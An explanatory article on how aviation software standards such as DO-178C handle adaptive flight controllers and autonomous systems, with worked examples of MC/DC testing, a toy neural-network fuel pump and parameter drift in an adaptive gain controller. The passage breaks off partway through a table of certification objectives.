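# Certifying autonomous systems under standards written for deterministic software

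## What certification is and what these standards take for granted

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the rules that apply to it. When the product contains software, the authority relies heavily on published industry standards. The main one in aviation is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, an American association of aeronautical organisations. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems in industry, such as those that shut down a chemical plant before a tank bursts. Both standards were written with conventional software in mind, whose correct behaviour someone can write down in full and check before use. Some newer software keeps adjusting itself in operation, and some makes decisions that human pilots used to make. Engineers and regulators have argued for decades about whether an authority can certify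 such software, and on what evidence.

### Law, authority and standard

Laws, authorities and standards have different roles, as the American rules for large aeroplanes show. The law sets goals, such as the requirement in section 25.1309 of the airworthiness regulations that any catastrophic failure of an aeroplane's systems be "extremely improbable". The aviation authority, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), revised these rules in August 2024 with its final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

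The authority then judges whether a particular aircraft meets the goal. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes the sequence for a new type. The authority first consults the manufacturer and settles the certification basis, which consists of the regulations that apply and any special conditions. The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance, a method for showing that the design meets each rule. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which has no force of law, offers "acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with section 25.1309. For software, it accepts the DO-178 family of standards.

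In practice, developers have less freedom to use other methods than it appears. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, observed that nobody had defined the alternatives, so developers generally treated the previous edition, DO-178B, as a list of requirements. Rushby adds that a manufacturer with a different method has to show that it serves the intent of the objective it replaces, and that for most objectives nobody has written the intent down.

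People outside the authority do much of the daily checking. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) divides the work into three roles: developers produce the evidence, designated engineering representatives evaluate it, and the authority oversees the representatives. The paper also compares this arrangement with those in other industries.

The FAA approves the representatives, but the companies whose work they check pay their salaries. Rushby concedes that this looks bad but thinks it is defensible, because insiders know the system better than outsiders would and the arrangement provides more people to do the checking.

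The authority approves software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine and issues no separate certificate for it. This fits how the rules grade danger, since the same code can be harmless in one installation and deadly in another.

### How severity sets the rigour

Safety engineers assessing the computer that moves fuel between an airliner's tanks begin by asking what could go wrong and how badly it would affect the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA circular sorts these "failure conditions" into five classes and gives four of them a range for the average probability per flight hour. DO-178C has a matching software level for each class, from A to E. The fuel examples below are illustrations, since a real classification depends on the aircraft.

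| Class | Effect | Fuel-system illustration | Probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | All engines lose their fuel far from a runway | About 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Fuel collects in one wing and the pilots struggle to hold the aircraft level | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
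| Major | Significant loss of margin or significant extra workload | The gauges fail and the crew must calculate the remaining fuel | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin or slight extra workload | Automatic balancing stops, with a clear alert, and the crew takes over with switches | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | A maintenance log loses some entries | No target | E |

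Rushby reconstructs the arithmetic behind the one-in-a-billion figure. Suppose a type has a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million hours. Suppose each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. For no such failure to be expected in the life of the fleet, each condition must occur at a rate no higher than roughly 1 / (10⁷ hours × 100 conditions), or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figure can also be derived from the accident record. An earlier generation of aircraft had about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Dividing that rate among the same 100 conditions again gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

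These assumptions are dated, because recent types fly in the thousands, for more hours a year and over more years. By the same arithmetic, a fleet with ten times the flying hours should expect ten times as many catastrophes if every condition is exactly at its limit. Rushby adds that the actual safety record has improved, so the figure has survived as a convention. The FAA treats it as a guideline that supplements engineering judgement. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be. The designer therefore has to assume that any one component will fail on any flight.

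Probabilities suit pumps and valves better than code. Engineers can test a simple device exhaustively, but a complex system may have too many states to list, let alone test. For complex systems, the FAA instead accepts "development assurance", which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous that work has to be. If the fuel computer could starve every engine, its software belongs at Level A, where DO-178C requires the most evidence. The requirements at Level D are light enough that *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) presents a machine-learning workflow that meets them.

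### Specified, predicted and verified

Development assurance involves two checks. Validation establishes that the requirements are complete and correct, and verification establishes that the design meets them.

The fuel computer shows how one can succeed while the other fails. Suppose the requirement is to keep the left and right tanks level by pumping from the fuller to the emptier. The programmers implement this perfectly, and every test passes. Then the left tank springs a leak, and the computer pumps good fuel into it until both tanks are nearly dry. Verification found nothing wrong because the code did match its requirement. The requirement was the mistake. According to Rushby, most software errors are of this kind. (Usage varies: Jacklin calls the testing of finished code against its requirements "validation", which the FAA would count as verification.)

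Both checks assume that correct behaviour "can be specified, predicted, and verified prior to operation", as Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) state in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the FAA. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) make the stronger claim, in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a report for NASA, that engineers must specify the behaviour completely. Before the system enters service, somebody must be able to write down what it should do in the situations it will meet, work out what it will do, and confirm that the two agree.

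Certification also requires that the software examined be the same software that flies. Rushby (2008) points out in *Runtime Certification* that traditional certification needs the software and its supporting evidence in their final form. Ordinary software meets this condition without effort, so it is easy to overlook, but an adaptive system modifies its functions at run time, after the examination is over.

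### Deterministic, predictable, adaptive, autonomous

Writers on this subject often use these four words almost interchangeably, which makes it hard to see which part of the assumption a given system violates.

A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same. It is predictable if engineers can say in advance what it will do, accurately enough for the purpose. It is adaptive if it changes its own behaviour during operation, using feedback from itself or its surroundings. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as autonomous if it makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision.

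A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 is deterministic, but the heating's state at 20 degrees depends on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. The definition of determinism therefore has to mention internal state. The thermostat is also entirely predictable. It uses feedback but isn't adaptive, because its rule never changes. It is autonomous in a limited sense, because nobody supervises it. Fisher and colleagues grant that it makes decisions but see no benefit in describing anything so simple in terms of goals and beliefs.

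A conventional autopilot may look adaptive because its gains, the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to an error, can change in flight. The right gains differ between low and high speed, so many flight controllers carry a table of gains and pick the set that fits the current airspeed and altitude. Wilkinson and colleagues do not count this as adaptation, since engineers worked out every entry beforehand and can test each one. The autopilot is also not fully autonomous, because the crew tells it what to do and monitors it.

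Suppose a controller can retune itself. It multiplies the error in the aircraft's pitch by a gain, and raises the gain whenever the aircraft responds too weakly. Two identical aircraft start with a gain of 2.0. One flies without incident, and its gain stays the same. The other's tail is damaged, and its software raises the gain to 2.6. For the same error of 5 degrees, the first controller now commands 10 degrees of elevator and the second commands 13. Both computers are deterministic, but their commands differ because they have different learned states, the internal values that each has reached through its own history.

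Adaptive software is usually deterministic. In *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin (2006) told control engineers that an adaptive controller should behave the same way again given the same starting conditions and input history, but that nobody can reproduce on demand the environment it learns from. He did worry about having to restart a controller in mid-flight. An adaptive controller does lose predictability. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that one can predict its performance only by knowing its learning history, which has not yet happened at the time of certification.

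Conversely, when a program runs several threads at once, the order of its calculations can vary from run to run, but the aircraft still behaves as expected if the whole computation always finishes correctly before its deadline. Wilkinson and colleagues found the words "deterministic" and "nondeterministic" so ambiguous that they stopped using both for the rest of their study.

The last example is an agent that chooses a drone's route and flies it without asking anyone. It is autonomous, but it need not be adaptive, because its planning rules may never change. Whether it is deterministic depends on how it plans. Some planners search the possible routes in a fixed order, while others try routes at random, a technique that *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) lists as inherently non-deterministic. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026)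 notes that a fixed AI model which samples its outputs can also answer the same input differently each time. But the paper goes too far in treating neural networks generally as a breach of determinism. A trained network that neither samples nor keeps learning can be as repeatable as a thermostat. The difficulty with such a network is that no engineer can trace its behaviour back to written requirements.

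The assumption therefore fits the retuning controller and the route-choosing agent poorly for different reasons. Engineers can specify fairly well that the controller should keep the aircraft stable and responsive, but they cannot predict what state it will be in. The agent is harder to specify in the first place, because someone would have to define a good decision for every situation, including the rare ones in which a sensible person would break a rule.

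### One approval for the aircraft, another for the pilot

Until recently nobody had to write that down, because a person made those decisions, and authorities approve people separately. Certifying people is a much older practice, which Fisher and colleagues trace to the craft guilds of the 12th century. In aviation, authorities issue a type certificate for a design based on what the machine does, and license a pilot based on whether that person has the knowledge, skill and judgement to be in charge of it.

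The two approvals depend on each other. Under the FAA circular, a manufacturer may rely on the crew's response when arguing that a failure is tolerable. For example, if the fuel system can lose its automatic balancing, the manufacturer may show that an alert will appear, that the pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to correct the problem in time. Pilots and human-factors specialists review these claims, sometimes with simulator trials. The FAA does not ask for the probability of crew error because it does not consider such estimates feasible. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew will respond correctly. Several of the severity classes also depend on how much extra work a failure gives the crew.

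Without a pilot, both approvals are incomplete. The aircraft's safety analysis relied on the pilot to take corrective action. Software must now supply the judgement that the pilot's licence certified, but no one examines software for a licence, and the aircraft standards were never meant to assess it in that role. Bhattacharyya and colleagues expected this change, with unmanned aircraft flying alongside crewed ones and software making the high-level decisions. What evidence could justify certifying software that changes after it is examined, or that supplies the judgement authorities have so far sought only in people?

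## How DO-178C turns requirements into evidence

DO-178C is mostly a list of objectives. For each one, it suggests activities and describes the evidence that would show the objective has been met, but it leaves the choice of programming language and methods to the developer. In practice, developers break the intended behaviour into increasingly detailed requirements and keep records linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A small function of the fuel computer, with invented numbers, shows how this works.

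### From requirement to code

The aircraft's engineers begin with a system requirement that the crew receive a warning in flight when either wing tank is low. The warning runs in the same program as the pump controls, which are Level A because a fault in them could starve the engines of fuel. Unless the designers can show that a fault in the warning cannot affect the pumps, the warning is Level A too.

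Software engineers turn this into a high-level requirement, which specifies that the program must switch on the warning within two seconds if the left or right tank holds less than 600 kg and the aircraft is airborne. They then write low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), a project to automate the gathering of certification evidence, describes these as contracts on the individual software modules. In this example, they might require the software to read each gauge ten times a second, average the last ten readings, and compare the average with 600 kg.

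The system requirement does not mention averaging. The designers added it because fuel sloshes and a single reading may be misleading. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and Rushby notes that its effect on safety must be considered for the whole system. Averaging over one second delays the warning slightly, so someone has to confirm that the delay is harmless.

The central line of code is then short:

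`warning = (left < 600 or right < 600) and airborne`

Reviewers check each step against the one before it, from the system requirement down to the code. Traceability lets them work in both directions, so they can find requirements that no code implements and code that no requirement calls for, such as a mute option that a programmer added to be helpful. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, the standard uses traceability and predictable use of memory and processing time as proxies for safety and reliability, which nobody can inspect directly.

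### Four tests for three conditions

Testers derive their tests from the requirements and run them on the compiled program. They then measure structural coverage, using up to three criteria. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement. Decision coverage also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome while the other conditions stay fixed.

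The low-fuel decision has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations. Four well-chosen tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Left tank | Right tank | Airborne | Expected warning | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 kg | 900 kg | Yes | On | Starting point |
| 900 kg | 900 kg | Yes | Off | Only the left tank differs from the starting point, so the left tank matters |
| 900 kg | 550 kg | Yes | On | Only the right tank differs from the row above, so the right tank matters |
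| 550 kg | 900 kg | No | Off | Only "airborne" differs from the starting point, so being airborne matters |

Three tests are not enough. If one pair of tests differs only in the left tank and another only in the right, the third pair differs in both, so no pair isolates "airborne". In general, a decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, far fewer than the 2ⁿ combinations.

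The stricter criterion catches mistakes that decision coverage misses. Suppose the programmer forgot to check the right tank. With the right tank at 900 kg and the aircraft airborne, the program still gives the correct answer whether the left tank is low or full. Those two tests complete decision coverage without revealing the mistake, but the test with a low right tank reveals it.

If the tests leave some code unexercised, the engineers have to find out why. They may have missed a test or a requirement, or the code may serve no purpose. Rushby therefore credits MC/DC with making the testing thorough, forcing the requirements to be about as detailed as the branches of the code, and revealing code that no requirement reaches. Because the standard doesn't state these purposes, a manufacturer could propose a substitute that tests just as thoroughly but loses the other two benefits without anyone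 noticing.

### Levels, independence and reviews

Rushby gives the number of objectives at each level of DO-178B, the 1992 edition. The coverage criteria are the same in both editions.

| Software level | Objectives in DO-178B | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | 65 | Statement and decision |
| C | 57 | Statement |
| D | 28 | None |

Level E software has no objectives to meet. The total rose slightly in DO-178C, to about 71 by the count of Shankar and colleagues.

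In DO-178B, Level A adds only one objective to Level B, MC/DC, but it also requires independence for more of the objectives. Independence means that the person who verifies an item is not the person who produced it. If one engineer wrote the low-level requirements for the fuel warning, a different engineer has to review them, though both may work for the same company. This helps catch mistakes that the author would overlook, but it is less effective against an assumption that the whole company shares.

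The authority, or the company engineers it has approved to act for it, reviews the work at four stages: planning, development, verification and completion. At the planning stage, the fuel computer's reviewer would read how the company intends to meet each objective. During development, the reviewer might pick the low-fuel requirement and follow its links down to the code. At the verification stage, the reviewer might follow them on to the tests, the results and the coverage figures. At completion, the reviewer checks whether the finished software matches the plans and which known problems remain open.

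The authority receives only a small part of this material. In Europe, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *AMC 20-115D* (2017), requires the company to submit certain key documents and to produce any of the rest on request. (The European equivalent of DO-178C is ED-12C, published by EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart.) Shankar and colleagues describe certification as the part of developing safety-critical software that takes the most time and money.

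### When the behaviour is in the numbers

If the programmer of the fuel warning types 650 instead of 600, all four tests in the table still pass, because 550 is below both figures and 900 is above both. The tests therefore achieve full MC/DC even though the threshold is wrong. DO-178C has other defences against this mistake. It calls for tests near the edges of each range, where a warning at 601 kg would reveal the error. A reviewer can also compare the single number in the code with the one in the requirement.

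A neural network consists almost entirely of such numbers. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a curve. Training sets the weights. For example, a tiny network could control the pump between the wing tanks. Its inputs are *d*, how many tonnes heavier the left tank is, and *r*, the aircraft's roll in tens of degrees, positive when the left wing is down. Its output *p* is the pump speed as a fraction of the maximum, positive when fuel moves from left to right.

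*h*₁ = tanh(0.5*d* + 0.2*r*)

*h*₂ = tanh(−0.3*d* + 0.8*r*)

*p* = 0.6*h*₁ + 0.4*h*₂

The function tanh is a smooth curve that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. We assume that the engineers have verified the routine that computes it. A single test with the left tank one tonne heavier and the wings level (*d* = 1, *r* = 0) runs all three lines and gives *p* = 0.16, so the pump gently moves fuel out of the heavier tank, as it should. Statement coverage is 100%, and since the code contains no decisions, the stricter criteria require no further tests.

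If the weight 0.2 is changed to −2, the same test still has full coverage and still gives 0.16, because the altered weight is multiplied by a roll of zero. But if the left wing drops by ten degrees, the original network pumps from left to right at 0.55 of full speed, while the altered one pumps from right to left at 0.36, into the tank that is already too heavy.

The mismatch gets worse as networks grow. A network with a million weights can run on a short loop, so one test may still cover all the code. Some networks use a cut-off in place of a smooth curve, which can put a branch in the code, but one or two tests will usually exercise it both ways. Engineers can test a network far more heavily than this, and the requirement-based tests in DO-178C would oblige them to, but they lose a way of judging when those tests are enough. They also lose the pressure to write detailed requirements that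 Rushby found in MC/DC, because code without branches can reach full coverage however vague its requirements are.

### Why software has no failure rate

Safety engineers can estimate how often a fuel pump will fail from the record of similar pumps that wore out, but software does not wear out. The fuel warning with 650 typed in place of 600 is wrong whenever the lower tank holds between 600 and 650 kg in flight, and right at all other times. Its failure rate depends on how often that happens, and if the engineers knew it could happen, they would correct the mistake.

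Testing cannot supply the missing figure either, at least for Level A. To show directly that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about a billion hours without a failure. A thousand computers running continuously would need about 114 years, and any change to the program would put the result in doubt. Early safety standards borrowed failure rates from hardware, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, but specialists now broadly accept that nobody can demonstrate such figures for software.

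DO-178C therefore requires evidence of correctness, and more of it at the higher levels. Rushby finds it puzzling that extra evidence of correctness should make failures rarer, as the aircraft's safety analysis requires. Building on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, he argues that the evidence supports a claim of "possible perfection". Perfect software never causes a safety failure, however long it runs. This is a stronger property than correctness, because correct software may follow a bad requirement. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but more assurance work should raise our degree of belief that it is.

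The argument then needs only one inequality:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Industries treat the two factors differently. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, so they set the first factor, the chance of imperfection, to 1. They then require enough random testing to show that the second, the chance that imperfect software fails, is below, typically, one in a thousand. If they accepted that assurance work had reduced the chance of imperfection to one in ten, testing would have to show only one in a hundred. Aviation regulators instead assume that imperfect software will fail, so they set the second factor to 1 and rely on assurance to make imperfection unlikely.

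Taken literally, this means that Level A work leaves about a one-in-a-billion chance that the software contains any dangerous flaw. Rushby does not believe this figure. From recorded incidents, he estimates that recent aircraft software fails at a rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, which DO-178B does not count as evidence but which plausibly keeps the second factor below 10⁻³. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives a chance of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand, which is still impressive but 100,000 times weaker than the literal reading. Rushby concedes that the calculation is a sketch, and it ignores the difference between failures per hour and failures per use.

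### How good the record is

When Rushby wrote in 2011, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. Software had also saved lives by warning pilots of approaching ground. These warnings had largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented crews flew sound aircraft into terrain, which used to account for half of all aviation deaths.

He is cautious about crediting DO-178B for this. Investigators examine every accident and incident, and their findings shape the next generation of rules. Airliners resemble one another and change in steps every 10 or 20 years, slowly enough for a committee to keep up. Few companies make aircraft systems, most of them have long experience, and Boeing and Airbus used to watch their suppliers closely. Any of these factors could explain much of the record, and some were already weakening as manufacturers outsourced software to firms without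 the same traditions.

Software was nevertheless involved in one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents. Rushby calls some of the flaws egregious and wonders how they got through. Essentially all of them came from bad requirements, and none from programming errors. This suggests that DO-178B is good at making code match its requirements but weaker at the earlier step of translating the aircraft's needs into software requirements. Researchers can't easily check this because companies don't publish their internal data. Rushby concludes that the approach seems to work rather well, but that nobody knows exactly how well, or why. One critic quoted in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* calls belief in the standard's effectiveness "superstition, not science or engineering".

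The record has also worsened since 2011. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software worked as designed, so the danger came from its requirements, not from a coding error. Depending on correct requirements is an even more serious weakness for software whose requirements are hard to write.

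### From DO-178B to DO-178C

The FAA recognised DO-178B in January 1993, a month after its publication. By the 2000s, engineers were generating code from diagrams and proving properties of programs mathematically, but DO-178B gave them little guidance on either. It allowed alternative methods, but much of its language on verification used the word "test", so a company that had proved a property of its software might still have to run all the tests.

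The committee that produced DO-178C left the core of the standard largely unchanged. Rushby describes the new edition as essentially a series of supplements to the old one. The supplements appeared with DO-178C in December 2011, and the FAA recognised them in *AC 20-115C* (2013). One covers object-oriented programming, but the others matter more for unconventional software.

The formal methods supplement, DO-333, lets mathematical proof replace some testing. A proof can cover all inputs instead of one set at a time. The supplement requires any formal model to be conservative and the analysis to be sound, which means the analysis may raise false alarms but may not miss an error. For the tiny pump network, an engineer could try to prove that the pump never moves fuel towards the heavier tank. The proof would fail even for the original weights, because with the left tank a tonne heavier and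 the *right* wing ten degrees down, the network pumps at 0.15 of full speed into the left tank. Achieving full coverage did not reveal this. But the method works only because someone could write the property down, and it establishes nothing about properties that nobody thought to state.

The model-based supplement, DO-331, covers software that engineers specify as a working model, often a diagram that they can simulate and turn into code automatically. Rushby points out that such models blur the distinctions between high-level requirements, low-level requirements and code, and many objectives depend on those distinctions. Companies are also tempted to claim too much from simulation, so EASA expects them to name each objective they intend to satisfy by simulation and to justify in detail how the simulation fully satisfies it.

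DO-330 deals with tools. DO-178B set lighter requirements for checking programs than for compilers because a faulty compiler can put an error into the software, while a faulty checking program can only overlook one. But an overlooked error is more dangerous if a company drops some of its tests because the checking program found nothing wrong. DO-178C therefore adds an intermediate category for tools used this way and sorts all tools into five qualification levels. This lets companies rely on powerful automated analysis if they provide more evidence about the tool.

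The new edition also introduced the parameter data item, a set of data that influences what the software does without changing the compiled code, such as a table of fuel limits for different versions of an aircraft. If a company has shown that the program handles every permitted file properly, it can verify such a file separately and later replace it without repeating all the work on the program. This also matters for software that stores its rules and plans as data. The weights of a neural network would fit the provision well in form, but the company must also show that the data are correct. An engineer can look up the right value for a fuel limit, but no requirement specifies whether a weight in the pump network should be 0.2 or −2, both of which are permitted.

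The supplements therefore allowed new kinds of evidence and new ways of producing software, but they still assume that someone can state beforehand what the software should do. Even these changes are optional for some companies. EASA allows a manufacturer to develop new software with its old DO-178B processes if those processes have no known deficiencies, have already produced certified software at the same level or higher, and have not changed significantly. A manufacturer that does this may not claim to have met DO-178C.

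### The standard in 2025 and 2026

The text of DO-178C has not changed since 2011. The FAA currently recognizes it through its advisory circular *AC 20-115D*, issued in July 2017. A company that chooses to use the circular must follow it "in all applicable respects".

In December 2025, RTCA approved a plan to update DO-178C's companion documents on tools and model-based development, along with its collection of supporting information (*Program Management Committee Meeting Summary*, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-117* page, for the working group that shares the task, gives target dates in 2029 and 2030 and lists no revision of the core standard.

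A nearer change concerns commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software, whose developers seldom kept the records that DO-178C requires. RTCA and EUROCAE are preparing a supplement, called DO-395 in America and ED-337 in Europe. EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2* page still listed it as a draft after its target date of June 2026. The FAA (2026) links it to a future circular, AC 20-115E, which the FAA (2025) had described as only a potential revision. It is unclear how far up the levels the supplement will apply. At the December meeting, an FAA representative told RTCA that the agency wanted to see the finished document, and how industry used it, before deciding about Levels A and B.

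Europe may get a separate, lighter scheme for less dangerous uses. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-356* (2026) invited comments until August on a draft that sets minimum software processes for drones, small aircraft and drone traffic management services, while leaving developers more freedom in their methods. RTCA held an invitation-only workshop on AI for its members in November 2025, which the FAA missed because of a government shutdown. RTCA also agreed with the standards body SAE to avoid duplicating each other's work on AI.

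## Where a self-adjusting flight controller fails the objectives

None of these revisions covers software that changes its own settings in flight. The FAA funded a study of this problem, in which NASA's Langley Research Center surveyed adaptive technology and Honeywell, an avionics manufacturer, then checked one example controller against the objectives of DO-178B and DO-178C. Wilkinson and colleagues reported the results in 2016. Most of the difficulties they found come from the controller's learned state.

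### The controller they examined

An ordinary flight controller is easier to certify than a self-adjusting one. Rushby explains in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* that engineers design an ordinary controller using a mathematical model of the aircraft and verify its properties against that model. Dents, paint, dirt and loading make every real aircraft differ from the model, so the engineers also show that the controller has margins, meaning that it would stay stable with somewhat more gain or delay than they expect. The software must then implement the design exactly, and flight tests check the result.

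An adaptive controller compares how the aircraft responds with how it should respond, and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. A fixed design has to compromise over a range of conditions, while an adaptive one can tune itself to current conditions. Jacklin adds that a table of gains can cover any conditions that engineers list beforehand, but nobody can list every way a wing might be damaged or a control surface might jam.

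Adaptive systems differ so much that Wilkinson and colleagues thought it infeasible to assess them all together. Their example is a flight controller that keeps updating its parameters on board, using a model of the expected response. The controller uses fixed settings until the new values are triggered by an event such as a pilot's command, a warning from the aircraft's health-monitoring system, or a failure. The team set two safety requirements at the start. The parameters must stay within ranges that guarantee stability, and the control error must shrink to nearly zero.

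The team left out gain-scheduled controllers because the standard methods already cover them. It also left out neural networks that are trained beforehand and then frozen, and an example from Langley's part of the study suggests why. Goodrich and Barron Associates trained a network to work out an aircraft's fuel level from its tank sensors, replacing a large lookup table. They froze the network, checked it against independent data, and showed mathematically that it could not produce wild readings between the test points. After that, the concerns about using it were much the same as for a conventional design. The team also excluded programs that rewrite themselves and programs that evolve by random mutation, because both seemed extremely difficult to model.

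### A controller with one gain

The main problem appears even in a controller that learns a single number. Let *x* be the aircraft's pitch error in degrees, *x*′ its rate of change in degrees per second, and *u* the controller's correction.

*x*′ = *ax* + *u*

*u* = −*kx*

*k*′ = *gx*²

The number *a* describes how unstable the aircraft is, and the controller is not given its value. The gain *k* rises whenever there is an error, at a speed that depends on the learning rate *g*. Suppose *a* and *g* are both 1 and *k* starts at 0. Combining the first two lines gives *x*′ = (1 − *k*)*x*, so the error grows while *k* is below 1 and shrinks once *k* is above 1.

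Engineers can prove that this controller always recovers, with a method that the Russian mathematician Alexandr Lyapunov published in his doctoral thesis of 1892. The lecture notes *Lecture 4 — Lyapunov Stability* give the main idea: if a system keeps losing energy, it must be stable. The "energy" need not be physical. For this controller, a suitable choice is

*V* = *x*² + (*k* − 2)²

*V* changes at the rate 2*x* · (1 − *k*)*x* + 2(*k* − 2) · *x*², which simplifies to −2*x*². *V* therefore never rises, so the error and the gain both stay bounded. The gain also never falls, because it changes at the rate *x*², which is never negative. Since the gain is bounded and never falls, it must level off, which can happen only if the error goes to zero.

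This proof covers every starting point, which no amount of testing could do. It also works for any value of *a* if we replace the 2 in the formula with a number larger than *a*.

A small change shows where the gain ends up. With 1 in place of 2, the rate of change is exactly zero, so *x*² + (*k* − 1)² keeps its initial value. If the error starts at *x*₀, the final gain is

*k* = 1 + √(1 + *x*₀²)

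The gain settles at about 2.41 after an initial error of 1 degree, and at about 3.24 after an initial error of 2 degrees. Both controllers have worked correctly. But if a gust now gives each aircraft an error of 1 degree, the first controller commands a correction of about 2.41 and the second a correction of about 3.24.

Each later upset raises the gain again. A second 1-degree upset raises the first controller's gain from 2.41 to 2.73, and four 1-degree upsets produce the same gain as a single 2-degree upset. To work out the right command for a 1-degree error, a tester would need to know the size of every upset since the controller was first switched on.

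The software is deterministic once the learned state is specified, as Wilkinson and colleagues say of their own example. The program needs only two lines, one to compute the command and one to update the gain, so a single test achieves full structural coverage. But the gain can take infinitely many values, and a test run establishes the result for only one of them.

The proof also leaves out how quickly the controller learns. The argument still holds when *g* is reduced from 1 to 0.01, provided the second term of *V* is divided by *g*. When *g* is 1, an error that starts at 1 degree peaks at 1.4 degrees after about 0.6 seconds, but when *g* is 0.01, it reaches 10 degrees after about 3 seconds before the controller brings it back. Jacklin considers this an important weakness of Lyapunov proofs, because a controller that has been proved stable may still learn too slowly to be useful.

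### How a small disturbance ruins it

The proof assumed that nothing else pushes on the aircraft. Suppose instead that a slightly bent control surface adds a constant 0.1 degrees per second:

*x*′ = (1 − *k*)*x* + 0.1

The error can no longer reach zero. It settles at about 0.1 / (*k* − 1), where the correction balances the push. Because some error always remains, the gain *k* keeps rising, at a rate of about 0.01 / (*k* − 1)². So *k* − 1 grows without limit, roughly as the cube root of 0.03*t*, where *t* is the time in seconds.

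| Time since the controller started with a 1-degree error | Gain | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.8 | 0.06 degrees |
| 1 hour | 5.8 | 0.02 degrees |
| 10 hours | 11 | 0.01 degrees |
| 100 hours | 23 | 0.005 degrees |
| 1,000 hours | 49 | 0.002 degrees |

The aircraft appears to fly better and better, and the correction stays close to 0.1, so neither the flight path nor the commands show what is happening to the gain. The same thing happens in more elaborate controllers. In a simulation from *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024), the learned values of a conventional adaptive design grew without bound under a persistent disturbance, even though the design controlled the system very well. Engineers call this growth parameter drift.

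A high gain is dangerous because real aircraft do not respond instantly. If each correction takes effect a tenth of a second late, this controller is stable only for gains between 1 and about 15. The gain passes 15 after roughly 26 hours, and the aircraft begins to oscillate. The learning rule treats the oscillation as error and raises the gain further, which makes the oscillation worse.

The obvious remedy is to cap the gain. With a cap of 10, the gain stops growing after about seven hours, leaving an error of about 0.01 degrees. A cap also makes verification more manageable, because engineers can study gains from 0 to 10 instead of every positive number. But the cap is difficult to choose, because it must be low enough to prevent the oscillation and high enough to stabilize the most unstable aircraft the controller may have to handle. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust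 Rocket Development* (2017) describes a controller in which a cap prevented drift, but notes that no well-defined procedure exists for setting one. Engineers can calculate the cap from the worst case they expect, or run the controller without one and see what values the gain reaches.

Another remedy is to let the gain decay slowly, for example with *k*′ = *x*² − 0.01*k*. This technique, called σ-modification, stops the drift, but in calm air the gain eventually falls below 1 and the aircraft becomes unstable again. Even with no disturbance, this controller ends up with an error of 0.1 degrees instead of zero. The error depends on how unstable the aircraft is, which nobody knows. If the aircraft were four times as unstable, the error would be 0.2 degrees. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) identifies the same weakness in the method generally.

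Engineers can also stop the learning whenever the error is small. With a dead zone of 0.05 degrees, the gain in this example stops rising at 3. But a push ten times as strong would raise it to 21, past the point where the oscillation begins, so this controller would still need a cap on the gain.

Such limits reduce the benefit of adapting. According to Langley's part of the study, adaptation is most valuable when damage has changed the aircraft far beyond what its designers assumed. For a controller meant for such emergencies, it may be infeasible to set the bounds in advance or provide a backup. Its approval might then rest entirely on mathematical analysis done before it enters service.

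### Which objectives become harder

Honeywell's engineers went through the DO-178B and DO-178C objectives in groups. For each, they asked what it was meant to achieve and whether their example controller made it harder to meet. The table sorts their main findings.

| Objective | Harder? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complete requirements at each level | Yes | The learned state depends on operating history, so the requirements may not define all of the behaviour |
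| Traceability | Yes | The links may fail to show that every intended function is present and no unintended one is |
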